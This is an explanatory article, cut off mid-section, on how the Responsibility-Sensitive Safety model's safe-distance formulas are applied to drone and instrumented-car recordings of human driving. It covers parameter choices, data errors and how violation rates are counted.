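# Testing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety against recorded human driving

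## What does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety check in a traffic recording?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model of careful driving. It consists of formulas for the distance a vehicle must keep from other vehicles and rules for how it must react when it gets too close. Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published the model in 2017 for self-driving cars. But the formulas need only positions, speeds and a few constants, none of which depends on who or what is driving, so researchers can also apply them to recordings of ordinary human traffic. A program leaves the recorded movements unchanged and checks, moment by moment, whether each car kept its distance and reacted as RSS requires.

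Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with the difficulty of proving safety by counting miles. They estimate the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that society would want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that takes about a billion hours on the road (30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour), and any change to the planning software restarts the count. Shorter tests prove little, because a system that averages one accident every N hours has a fair chance of completing N hours of testing without one. That chance is at least 13 per cent by their bound, and about 37 per cent when calculated directly.

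Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to be something a car can check while it drives. A rule against ever being in an accident would not work, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, has no move that guarantees it. RSS instead draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Reasonable care does not require preparing for everything that is physically possible. For example, a driver allows for the car in front braking hard, but not for it stopping instantly. RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers. Its formulas are based on five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Replays of motorway traffic mostly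 concern the first two.

Recorded human driving is relevant to this standard for machines because two of the model's goals concern people. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted the model to be "sound", meaning that its rules agree with how humans understand careful driving, and "useful", meaning that a car that obeys them does not drive so defensively that it blocks traffic. They also wanted it to be verifiable, which is a matter for proofs. The model can also accommodate human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the constants may differ between a robot and a person, since the robot usually reacts faster and can brake more effectively. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, adapted RSS to systems that assist a human driver.

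### The safe distance behind another car

Picture two cars in one lane. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The driver behind takes a moment to notice, and may even be speeding up during that moment. Then he brakes too, though less hard, until both cars stand still. The safe longitudinal distance is the smallest gap, bumper to bumper, at which the two do not touch:

$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

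Where this comes out negative, d is zero. The speeds of the rear and front car, $v_r$ and $v_f$, come from the recording. The other four quantities form the parameter set, and the analyst has to supply them:

- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake;
- a is the strongest acceleration that the rear car might apply during that delay;
- $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rear car must at least deliver afterwards;
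- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first three terms of the formula add up the distance the rear car travels before it stops. It covers $v_r\rho$ during the response time at its present speed, and another ½aρ² if it accelerates throughout. By then it is travelling at $v_r + \rho a$, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

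The names $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are easy to confuse because both describe braking in an emergency. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model's logic, Hasuo (2022) describes $b_{\min}$ as the strongest braking that is still comfortable and $b_{\max}$ as emergency braking. He also points out that the proof depends on $b_{\min}$ being the smaller of the two. If the cars reach the same speed, the front car, braking at $b_{\max}$, slows down faster from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and comparing the two stopping points is enough. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the gap could be smallest partway through, and the cars could touch then even though their computed stopping points showed no collision.

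A recording gives no information about most of the parameters. A drone can measure a car's speed as 97 km/h, but not how hard the car could brake or how soon its driver would notice a hazard. $b_{\max}$ is more a judgement about what is reasonable than a physical quantity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that with an infinite $b_{\max}$, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it stood still. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the same point with the example of a race car, saying that a driver who had to allow for the best brakes in the world would stay absurdly far back. Both would leave it to regulators to set the values.

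A gap shorter than d means that the cars would collide if the front car braked at $b_{\max}$ and the rear driver accelerated throughout the response time, then braked no harder than $b_{\min}$. It does not mean that a crash is near, since two cars can travel 30 metres apart at a steady 100 km/h for an hour without colliding.

### One pair of cars, three parameter sets

The effect of the parameters is easiest to see in a single case, with both cars travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) applied RSS to drone recordings of German motorways with a response time of 0.6 seconds. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) assumed 0.5 seconds, but with weaker braking by the rear car and harder braking by the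 front car than the first study did. They also tried a response time of 2 seconds in a sensitivity analysis.

| | Reimann and colleagues | Hekmatnejad and colleagues | Hekmatnejad and colleagues, slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | 0.6 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Acceleration a | 5 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
| Rear car's braking $b_{\min}$ | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Front car's braking $b_{\max}$ | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
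| Travel at present speed during ρ | 16.7 m | 13.9 m | 55.6 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.9 m | 0.7 m | 11.0 m |
| Rear car's stopping distance | 78.9 m | 116.5 m | 188.0 m |
| Front car's stopping distance (subtract) | 48.2 m | 38.6 m | 38.6 m |
| Safe longitudinal distance | about 48 m | about 92 m | about 216 m |
| Time gap | 1.7 s | 3.3 s | 7.8 s |

The time gap in the last row is the distance divided by the follower's speed. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page presents the two-second rule as the human counterpart of the formula. At this speed, the rule gives a distance of 56 metres, which satisfies RSS with Reimann's values but is 37 metres too short with Hekmatnejad's.

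The braking rates account for almost all of the difference between 48 and 92 metres. The rear car's weaker brakes add 38 metres and the front car's stronger ones add 10, while the slightly shorter response time subtracts 3. Hasuo quotes another set, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and rates of 2, 4 and 8 m/s², which gives 61 metres. This distance is longer than the one from Reimann's set, even though the response time is half as long, because the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² rather than 6.

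The 216 metres may be unrealistically long. With these values, the rear car accelerates at 5.5 m/s² for two seconds, from 100 to 140 km/h, before the driver brakes. Drivers who are slow to notice brake lights surely don't usually accelerate that hard as well. Setting a to zero and keeping the two seconds reduces the distance to 113 metres, so nearly half of the 216 metres comes from the acceleration assumption. The assumption distorts the distance greatly at a response time of two seconds, though only a little at half a second.

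The required distance also rises more than in proportion to speed, unlike under a two-second rule. When both cars drive at 50 km/h instead of 100, Reimann's values give 21 metres, a time gap of 1.5 seconds rather than 1.7, and Hekmatnejad's give 33 metres, or 2.3 seconds rather than 3.3. The front car's speed matters too. With Reimann's values, a follower at 100 km/h needs 48 metres if the front car is also doing 100, 27 metres if it is doing 120, and none if it is doing more than about 141. If the front car is standing still, the follower needs 97 metres.

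### Sideways distance, and when a situation is dangerous

The safe lateral distance follows the same pattern for sideways movement. Two cars travel side by side. During the response time, both accelerate sideways toward each other, and then both brake until their sideways speed is zero. The formula adds the sideways distances the two cars cover in these two phases, counting any initial drift away from the other car as negative. It then adds a small margin, μ, because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

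Two cars that are not drifting sideways need 1.9 metres between them with Hekmatnejad's lateral values (3 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, and a margin of 0.4 metres) and 1.1 metres with Reimann's (1.5 m/s² for both, no margin). Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, have 1.8 metres between them, so under the stricter values they are too close just by driving in adjacent lanes. With those values and a response time of 2 seconds, the safe lateral distance grows to 24 metres, which is wider than most carriageways.

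RSS defines a situation as dangerous when both the lateral and longitudinal distances to another vehicle are too short. Being too close in only one direction is harmless, since every car that follows another in its lane has almost no lateral distance, and every car that overtakes briefly has no longitudinal distance. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure risk in traffic, expresses this definition as a measure that equals 1 if any other vehicle is too close in both directions and 0 otherwise. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses the same definition. With the 24-metre lateral distance from the previous paragraph, the lateral half of the test no longer excludes anything, so a car two lanes over counts as if it were straight ahead.

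The danger threshold time is the moment a dangerous situation begins, which is when the second of the two distances becomes too short. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention that early versions of the Mobileye paper called it the "blame time". What each vehicle has to do depends on which distance became too short last.

Suppose one car follows another and slowly closes in on it. The lateral distance was too short all along and the longitudinal distance became unsafe last, so the proper response is longitudinal. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

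Suppose two cars drive level with each other in neighbouring lanes, a safe lateral distance apart, and one begins to drift toward the other. This time the lateral distance is the last to become unsafe, so the required response is lateral. After the response time, the drifting car must brake its sideways movement, and from then on neither car may move toward the other. The car that kept straight need not slow down. The fifth rule applies only if the drifting car keeps drifting. The other driver must then brake or swerve if that avoids the crash without causing another.

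Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car on a multi-lane road responds in this way, no two cars collide. A collision can only happen in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins at a moment when the distance between the cars is still just sufficient. From that moment, the proper response keeps the cars from colliding until they are safe again.

### Too close, or too slow to respond

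Studies use "violation" in two senses. A distance violation is a moment at which the cars are too close. A response violation is a failure to carry out the proper response after the danger threshold time. The proof above concerns the response. Hasuo makes this explicit by defining a trajectory as compliant if, at every moment, either the distance is safe or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the distance was still safe. A car can therefore be too close for several seconds and still comply.

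Reimann and colleagues count a violation when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short, without checking for the proper response. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count failures to respond properly. *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) lists separate metrics for breaches of the safe distance and for the action a vehicle takes to recover.

One pair of cars from Hekmatnejad and colleagues has both cases within a few seconds. A car changed lanes and settled some 20 metres in front of another. At 5.4 seconds into the recording the gap was just long enough, and then it became too short. By 5.7 seconds it was long enough again. That is a distance violation and nothing more, since the response time of half a second had not yet run out and the follower had not accelerated too hard. Just after 5.8 seconds the gap became too short once more and stayed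 so. From 6.3 seconds on the follower should have been braking at 4 m/s² or harder, and it never did. (Nor did it hit anyone.)

A longer response time ρ increases the safe distance, so more cars count as too close, but it also gives drivers more time to restore that distance before they must brake.

That duty is harsh. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 14 km/h off a car's speed every second, and braking at 6 m/s² takes off 22 km/h. A driver who is two metres short of the safe distance will usually restore it gently by lifting his foot off the accelerator, but he still commits a response violation if this takes longer than ρ. Hasuo concedes that proper responses can be harsh in terms of comfort and fuel. A count of response violations therefore includes a good deal of mild and sensible driving but leaves out the short dips below the safe distance that a count of distance violations includes, so neither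 count can replace the other. If two cars are already too close when they enter the camera's view, the danger threshold time also lies before the recording starts, and nobody can tell whether the follower's time to react has run out.

### What a replay can find out

With these definitions, a parameter set and a recording, researchers can count how often people break the rules. They can count unsafe distances or improper responses, and report violations as a share of frames or of drivers, but these measures are not interchangeable. The results help researchers judge whether RSS is useful in its creators' sense. Weast, who worked at Intel, remarks that human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of avoiding a crash if the car ahead braked as hard as theoretically possible. RSS assumes only reasonable braking by the car ahead, so how many of these drivers break its rule depends on the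 analyst's choice of $b_{\max}$ and other values.

They can also check whether the danger threshold is crossed early enough before a crash or near-crash. A reasonable standard, from *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024), is that a warning should always come before the collision becomes unavoidable. (That paper tested time-to-collision and two other metrics, not RSS.) Under RSS, every crash comes with a warning by definition, because cars that touch are too close both longitudinally and laterally. But the warning can come too late, for instance when the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, or come so often in harmless traffic that it is of little use.

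The remaining question is which parameter values fit, and it involves a trade-off between the other two. Raising $b_{\min}$ or lowering $b_{\max}$ shortens the safe distance, so fewer ordinary drivers violate it, but the danger threshold then comes later in every event that ends in a crash.

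## Which recordings are used, and how does a trajectory become a violation count?

A violation count depends on the traffic as well as the parameter set. The safe distance grows with speed, so the same formulas require a much longer gap on an open motorway than in a rush-hour queue. Researchers use recordings either from cameras that film a stretch of road from above or from cars whose sensors record every trip.

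### Traffic filmed from above

The oldest of the widely used recordings comes from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a programme of the US Department of Transportation. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven synchronised cameras on the roof of a 30-storey building filmed about 500 metres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, on 13 April 2005. Software then calculated every vehicle's position each tenth of a second. The 45 minutes of data run from the build-up of afternoon congestion to the full rush hour. NGSIM also recorded 45 minutes of freeway traffic on US 101 in Los Angeles.

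Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, instead used a drone hovering beside German motorways, high enough that drivers would hardly notice it, to film at 25 frames a second. One camera covered the whole stretch, which avoided errors from joining images. Several later recordings use the same method. *AV Safety Metrics*, an Intel presentation by Elli, uses the Los Angeles counterpart of highD. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, list three drone recordings that extend beyond motorways: INTERACTION, inD and DeepUrban.

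| Recording | Roads | Method | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, freeway part | I-80 near San Francisco and US 101 in Los Angeles, 500 to 640 m each | Fixed cameras on tall buildings, 2005–2006 | 1.5 hours, about 9,200 vehicles |
| highD | Six motorway sites near Cologne, about 420 m each | Drone, 2017–2018 | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles |
| Los Angeles counterpart of highD | Two freeway sites | Drone | 3 hours, over 30,000 vehicles |
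| INTERACTION | Junctions, roundabouts and merges | Drone, published 2019 | 16 hours |
| inD | Urban junctions | Drone, published 2020 | 10 hours |
| DeepUrban | City traffic | Drone, published 2024 | 66 hours |
| SHRP 2 | Everyday trips from six places in the United States | Sensors in the drivers' own cars, 2010–2013 | 34 million miles, over 3,400 drivers |

Another drone recording, exiD, covers motorway lanes beside on-ramps. Li and Yang (2025) used it in *Data-driven analysis of ACC car-following time gaps for different driving contexts* to study the gaps drivers leave where others merge.

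NGSIM contains mostly slow traffic and highD mostly fast traffic. Totals given by Krajewski and colleagues imply an average speed of 29 km/h in NGSIM (5,071 km in 174 hours) and 101 km/h in highD (45,000 km in 447 hours). With Reimann's parameter set, two cars travelling at 29 km/h need 12 metres between them, and two cars at 101 km/h need 49. No vehicle in NGSIM averaged more than 75 km/h. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) searched highD for situations relevant to a regulation on automated lane keeping below 60 km/h and found that most of the traffic was too fast. A violation rate from either recording therefore describes one kind of motorway driving.

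Hekmatnejad and colleagues took their traffic data from CommonRoad, an online library for testing motion-planning software. It offers recorded traffic, and some invented scenes, as short scenarios in a common file format. They used 29 motorway scenarios, which had an average of 48 cars each, and each car was tracked for an average of 6.8 seconds.

### Why NGSIM needs repair

NGSIM is free and researchers know it well, but its measurements are poor. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that no cleaning or interpolation of the published positions could correct the errors. In *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (2024), they went back to the I-80 video and traced one major fault to the joins between cameras. Almost all neighbouring pictures overlapped by a few pixels,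 but NGSIM's makers had assumed that each picture began exactly where the previous one ended, so the data counted the shared strip twice in a car's trajectory.

Suppose the strip is half a metre wide and a car crosses it at 10 m/s. Over the half second around the join, the car appears to travel 5.5 metres instead of 5, so its speed appears to rise to 11 m/s and then fall back. Coifman and Li found such peaks in the median speed near each join in most lanes, with matching peaks in acceleration. The scale of the pictures also differed by as much as 5 per cent between neighbouring cameras.

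Other faults affect the vehicles and moments that matter most to RSS. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports that NGSIM's projection treats everything in the picture as lying flat on the road, which misplaces tall vehicles. It also reports errors at almost every shockwave, the wave of braking that runs backwards through a queue. A replay needs accurate data at those moments to show who braked, when and how hard. Krajewski and colleagues add that NGSIM sometimes puts two cars travelling side by side in the same lane, which makes overtaking look like a collision.

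Coifman and Li re-tracked the vehicles in the first I-80 period by hand. This removed the false peaks, and the new version tracks vehicles over a 14 per cent longer distance and includes 472 that the original left out. But they kept the original sideways positions for vehicles already in the data and recorded only the lane for the added ones. The repaired data are therefore much better suited to testing the rule on following distance than the rule on cutting in.

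### Cars that record their own trips

In an instrumented-car study, volunteers drive as usual while equipment in the car records them. SHRP 2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, is by far the largest recording here. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (Beale and Ali, 2025) describes 5.4 million trips with data on speed, pedal positions, acceleration and lane position. A forward radar measures the distance to the car ahead, and four video cameras film the inside and outside of the car. The Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study recorded drivers in China in the same way.

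These studies follow each driver through many situations, while drone footage records many drivers in the same situation. Krajewski and colleagues point out that the volunteers know about the equipment and may not represent drivers in general. A car's sensors also lose accuracy with distance and are blocked by surrounding vehicles, whereas a drone measures every vehicle in its picture about equally well.

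### From positions to a verdict

RSS measures distances along and across a lane, but a recording often gives positions on a map, so a program must first convert them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the conversion from Mobileye's own paper. They draw a curve along the middle of the lane and describe each car by its distance along the curve and its sideways offset from it, with the offset expressed as a fraction of the lane's width. In these coordinates, a car that follows the edge of a widening lane has no sideways speed, even though it moves away from the curve. Most of this work is already done for highD because Krajewski and colleagues rotated their videos until the lane markings ran horizontally.

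The program then measures the gap from bumper to bumper. NGSIM stores the position of each vehicle's front, so the program has to subtract the length of the car ahead. Otherwise, a 4.5-metre car makes the gap 4.5 metres too long, which is a modest error when the safe distance is 49 metres but a large one when it is 12. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' printed formula subtracts one car's position from the other's without accounting for vehicle length. If those positions are the midpoints of the cars, every gap comes out about one car length too long, and the replay misses some violations.

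Cameras record only positions, so speed and acceleration have to be calculated. Speed is the change in position from one frame to the next, divided by the time between them, and acceleration is the change in speed divided by the same time. Both steps amplify small errors. If each position in a video with 25 frames a second is off by 3 cm, independently of the frame before, the speed is typically off by about 1 m/s and the acceleration by about 46 m/s², several times what any car's brakes can deliver. Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the noise is milder than this, but the accelerations are still unusable without smoothing. Krajewski and colleagues used a smoothing method that estimates the motion at each moment from both earlier and later frames.

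Smoothing can itself distort the violation count. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, showed that the spread of accelerations in NGSIM depends on how widely the analyst smooths. This matters little for distance violations, which do not involve the measured acceleration, but it can decide whether a driver passes the response check. If a driver brakes at 4.5 m/s² for half a second, a one-second moving average never shows more than 2.25 m/s². A check that requires 4 m/s² would then count a violation even though the driver braked hard enough. Smoothing can also hide events that meet Elli's definition of safety-critical, which is braking at 4 m/s² or harder.

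To check the rule on following another car, the program then pairs each car with the nearest one ahead in its lane, and the pairing changes whenever a car changes lanes. Checking the rule on cutting in also requires the cars in neighbouring lanes. highD lists all these neighbours for every frame. For each pair, the program computes the safe longitudinal and lateral distances from the current speeds and marks the frame as dangerous if both actual distances are shorter than the safe ones.

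Studies differ in how they attribute violations. Elli's metric, designed for automated vehicles, counts a dangerous situation only if the vehicle under test caused it, so a driver who is cut off is not at fault. A plain count of dangerous frames also includes the seconds during which the driver who was cut off is restoring the gap.

To check the response, the program finds the last safe frame, notes which of the two distances became too short last, and tests from then on whether the cars keep within the limits. Because recorded samples are a tenth of a second apart, the two distances often appear to become too short at the same instant, which in theory practically never happens. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found many such cases and accepted either a longitudinal or a lateral response. Some pairs of cars are already too close when they come into view. For these, Hekmatnejad and colleagues added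 a rule that starts timing at the first frame, which more than doubled their number of violations.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The violation rate depends on what a study counts. Suppose a camera records 100 cars following another car for 10 seconds each, and 30 of them are too close for 3 seconds. Violations then take up 90 of the 1,000 recorded seconds, so the rate is 9 per cent of frames but 30 per cent of vehicles. If each follower has nine neighbours and the study counts pairs, 30 of the 900 pairs are violations, or 3.3 per cent. Adding 100 cars with no car ahead of them, filmed for the same time, would halve the rates for frames and vehicles.

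Hekmatnejad and colleagues count monitored cases. Their 29 scenarios average 48 cars each, with an average of 8.8 surrounding cars to monitor per car. Multiplying these figures gives about 12,250 cases, which agrees with their counts and percentages, so their unit appears to be one car paired with one of its neighbours. A driver who tailgates the car ahead but keeps a safe distance from everyone else adds one violation and about eight cases without a violation, which makes their violation rate look low compared with a rate per driver.

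The share of vehicles with a violation also rises with the time each one stays in view. Suppose every driver gets too close for 3 seconds once a minute, which is 5 per cent of the time. Recording each car for 6.8 seconds, as in the CommonRoad scenarios, would show 16 per cent of drivers too close at some point. Recording for 13.6 seconds, the median in highD, would show 28 per cent, and a full minute would show all of them. NGSIM's slow traffic stays in view for 68 seconds on average, so its share of offending vehicles could be several times highD's even if people drove identically. The share of frames would be 5 per cent in each case.

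Counting frames introduces a different bias, because slow vehicles stay in view longer. On highD's 420 metres of road, a truck at 80 km/h is visible for 19 seconds and a car at 120 km/h for 13, so the truck contributes 50% more frames. Beale and Ali add up miles driven instead, which gives the truck and the car equal weight over the same distance.

### How errors in speed spread

Errors in speed affect the verdict far more than errors in position. An extra 1 m/s in the follower's speed increases the safe distance by about

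$$\rho + \frac{v_r + \rho a}{b_{\min}}$$

metres. With Reimann's values at 100 km/h this is 0.6 + 30.8/6, or about 5.7 metres, and with Hekmatnejad's it is 8.1 metres. An error in the front car's speed works in the opposite direction, by $v_f/b_{\max}$, which is about 3.5 metres with Reimann's values. If a recording overstates both speeds by 1 m/s, as a wrong scale would, the two errors partly cancel and leave 2.3 metres. If it overstates one and understates the other, they add up to 9.2 metres, almost a fifth of the required 48.

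Position errors, by contrast, enter the gap only once. For highD, Krajewski and colleagues report mean errors below 3 cm in each direction against hand-drawn labels. Those labels were drawn on the same images, so the figure measures how accurately the software locates a car in the image, not how accurately the image maps to the road. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) reports larger errors for another set of video tracks, 22.5 cm lengthwise and 4.8 cm sideways. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), researchers timed vehicles on video as they passed fixed control points and treated the spacing error as the difference of two independent errors. On that assumption, a typical error of 22.5 cm in each vehicle's position makes the gap wrong by about 32 cm. An error of 0.06 m/s in the follower's speed has the same effect.

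Random errors of this size need not change the overall share of dangerous frames much, since some make a safe pair look dangerous and others do the reverse. They affect the response check more, because each false return to safety restarts the response time. One long dangerous situation can then split into several short ones that each end before the response time runs out, so the violation isn't counted. In the lane change that Hekmatnejad and colleagues examine closely, both danger thresholds depend on three samples in which the longitudinal distance was sufficient. The follower was travelling at roughly 10 m/s, where an error of 0.1 m/s shifts the safe distance by nearly 40 cm. With a slightly different smoother, there might have been only one threshold, or none.

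Noise also inflates any per-vehicle count, because one bad frame is enough to mark the whole track. Kurenkov and colleagues measured the share of road users whose acceleration or braking exceeded 6 m/s². It was above 9 per cent in Lyft and Argoverse 2, which were recorded with sensors on cars, and 0.00 per cent in DeepUrban, which was filmed by drone. The recordings come from different places, but driving style can hardly explain such a large difference. Some speeds in the Lyft data also reach almost 100 m/s.

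### What the recordings leave out

Camera recordings contain almost no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and at that rate the chance of finding one in highD's 447 vehicle-hours was about 1 in 2,200. Hard braking is also rare, at only 0.15 per cent of the cases in Elli's Los Angeles data. Researchers who want to study crashes therefore turn to instrumented cars, which have recorded far more driving. SHRP 2 covers 34 million miles, or about 1.1 million hours at 30 miles an hour.

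Short tracks also don't show whether a driver's behavior is habitual. A driver who follows too closely for all of his 13.6 seconds in highD may tailgate every day, or may have just let another car in. Only about 5,600 of the more than 11,000 lane changes in highD begin and end in view.

A camera also doesn't measure how well a car could have stopped. Krajewski and colleagues filmed in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so highD has no heavy rain or late-night driving. If a wet road reduced both of Reimann's braking rates by a third, the safe distance at 100 km/h would grow from 48 to 64 metres. highD distinguishes cars from trucks, but not loaded trucks from empty ones or good tyres from worn ones. The CommonRoad scenarios didn't give the vehicle type or road condition, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues used values for an average passenger car throughout.

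Recordings from above also don't show whether a driver is paying attention. A driver watching the brake lights three cars ahead looks the same as one reading a message, although their response times may differ by more than a second. SHRP 2's cameras inside the car can help distinguish them, but its radar points forward, so it cannot measure the distance to a car alongside or one approaching from behind.

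## How often do drivers follow more closely than the safe distance?

The measured rate of unsafe following depends on the RSS parameters used to calculate the safe distance. One way to choose these parameters is to base them on what cars can physically do. Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, describe their method as a search for reasonable parameters based on physical limits. Naumann, Wirth and colleagues (2021) analysed RSS parameters for car-following on German motorways.

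Tyre grip is the clearest of these limits. On a good dry road the coefficient of friction is about 0.82, and multiplying it by the acceleration of gravity gives a maximum braking rate of about 8 m/s². No ordinary car can brake much harder, so this caps $b_{\max}$. But it doesn't determine the response time or the rear car's braking, and the results below depend heavily on both.

### The same traffic with two response times

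The figure of 8 m/s² comes from Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, a study from 2016, the year before Mobileye published RSS. They wanted to know whether automated cars could keep a safe distance without leaving gaps so long that other drivers would keep cutting in. Their safe distance is

$$s = v_r\,\delta + \frac{v_r^2 - v_f^2}{2\,a_{\max}}$$

where δ is the response time. This is the RSS formula with equal braking rates for both cars and no acceleration during the response time. When both cars travel at the same speed, the stopping distances cancel and only $v_r\delta$ remains. A response time of two seconds then gives exactly the two-second rule.

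Two seconds is also the response time they chose for human drivers. Most drivers react within about a second but brake too gently at first. The average time to full braking was 2.2 seconds in simulator tests and 2.3 seconds on a track. For an automated car, they assumed 0.3 seconds, based on their own experience with such vehicles. They then applied both values to the same NGSIM recordings of 6,101 vehicles on US 101 during the morning rush and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard, a road with traffic lights.

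With an assumed response time of two seconds, 61.0 per cent of the data from US 101 and 51.6 per cent from Lankershim Boulevard fell short of the safe distance. With 0.3 seconds, the same recordings gave shares of 1.1 and 3.3 per cent. Small changes around 0.3 seconds made little difference. At 0.4 seconds, the shares were 1.5 and 4.1 per cent.

Althoff and Lösch call these percentages of vehicles, but their definitions count every vehicle again at each tenth of a second, so they are percentages of frames. They also leave out frames in which the gap is more than five times the safe distance, a limit that depends on the response time δ. At equal speeds, it includes gaps of up to 10 seconds when δ is 2 seconds, but only up to 1.5 seconds when δ is 0.3 seconds. The 1.1 per cent is therefore a share of frames in which cars were already following closely, and it would be lower as a share of all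 the frames counted when δ is 2 seconds.

The low figures may also be too low because of how distance was measured. Althoff and Lösch describe their measured value only as the recorded distance. If it ran from front bumper to front bumper, as NGSIM's positions do, it included the length of the car ahead. At 29 km/h, the average speed in NGSIM, 0.3 seconds is only 2.4 metres, so a car in slow traffic could hardly have broken the rule without hitting the car ahead. The figures for two seconds would also be too low, though by less.

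### Checking a traffic law on German motorways

German law requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote this and other motorway rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at each moment or within a given time, so that a program can check recordings against the rules. The researchers checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from the highD dataset.

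Their safe distance again leaves out acceleration during the response time. It assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds, and braking of 10 m/s² by the rear car and 10.5 m/s² by the front car. At 100 km/h, the safe distance is 10 metres, a time gap of 0.37 seconds. If another driver cuts in, the driver behind has three seconds to restore the distance before the program counts a violation.

Even so, 37.1 per cent of vehicles broke the rule at some point. That seems very high for a distance of about two car lengths. Overtaking may explain part of it. A car doing 120 km/h behind a truck doing 80 needs 42 metres under this formula, because its stopping distance is much longer than the truck's. A driver who pulls out at 35 metres breaks the rule, even though he never meant to follow the truck. The program also treats two vehicles as sharing a lane as long as any part of each is in it, so a car halfway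 into the next lane must still keep its distance from the truck. Maierhofer and colleagues don't separate such cases from steady tailgating.

Reimann and colleagues also used highD, but with a much longer safe distance. They chose the rear car's braking rate so that the RSS distance roughly matches the "halber Tacho" (half speedometer) rule taught to German drivers, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. The rule gives a gap of 50 metres at 100 km/h, or 1.8 seconds at any speed. They found 99,656 pairs of vehicles that were too close both lengthwise and sideways at some moment.

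This count cannot give a violation rate without the total number of pairs that the program examined. Comparing it with highD's 110,000 vehicles does not show that nearly every driver broke the rule, because one driver can be part of several pairs, as a follower and as a leader, and each lane change creates new pairs.

Rates per vehicle also don't show how far each driver fell short. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), a study of Waymo's motion data, scores how closely each driver conforms to a safety-distance rule, with 1 for strict compliance. Over half the drivers scored 1, and the total score across 14.3 million data points was 0.867, so most of the others fell short only slightly or only some of the time. The small cluster of drivers at the bottom of the scale may not have been reckless, since the study found perception errors in the data and did not correct them individually.

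More recent work uses the formulas for other purposes. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions against Maierhofer's safe distance, and *ScenePilot* (2026) uses the RSS distance to generate dangerous test scenes for automated cars. Neither use produces a violation rate for human drivers.

### A distance learned from traffic

Ahn and Kim tried to judge RSS without assuming a safe distance of their own. They trained a graph neural network on the speeds, accelerations and initial distances of cars in highD to predict how fast each car would be going. This kind of network represents objects as points and learns how strongly each one is linked to the others. Ahn and Kim's network learned several sets of weights, each with a weight for every link between two cars, and they kept the set that varied most.

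They then used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find a simple expression that reproduced the weights from the cars' speeds and accelerations. They allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that a car could compute the result quickly. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and are not distances, so a last step scaled the expression to fit the gaps in the recording. The result was

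$$d = \frac{v_r^2 + v_f + a_r + v_r}{2\,v_f}$$

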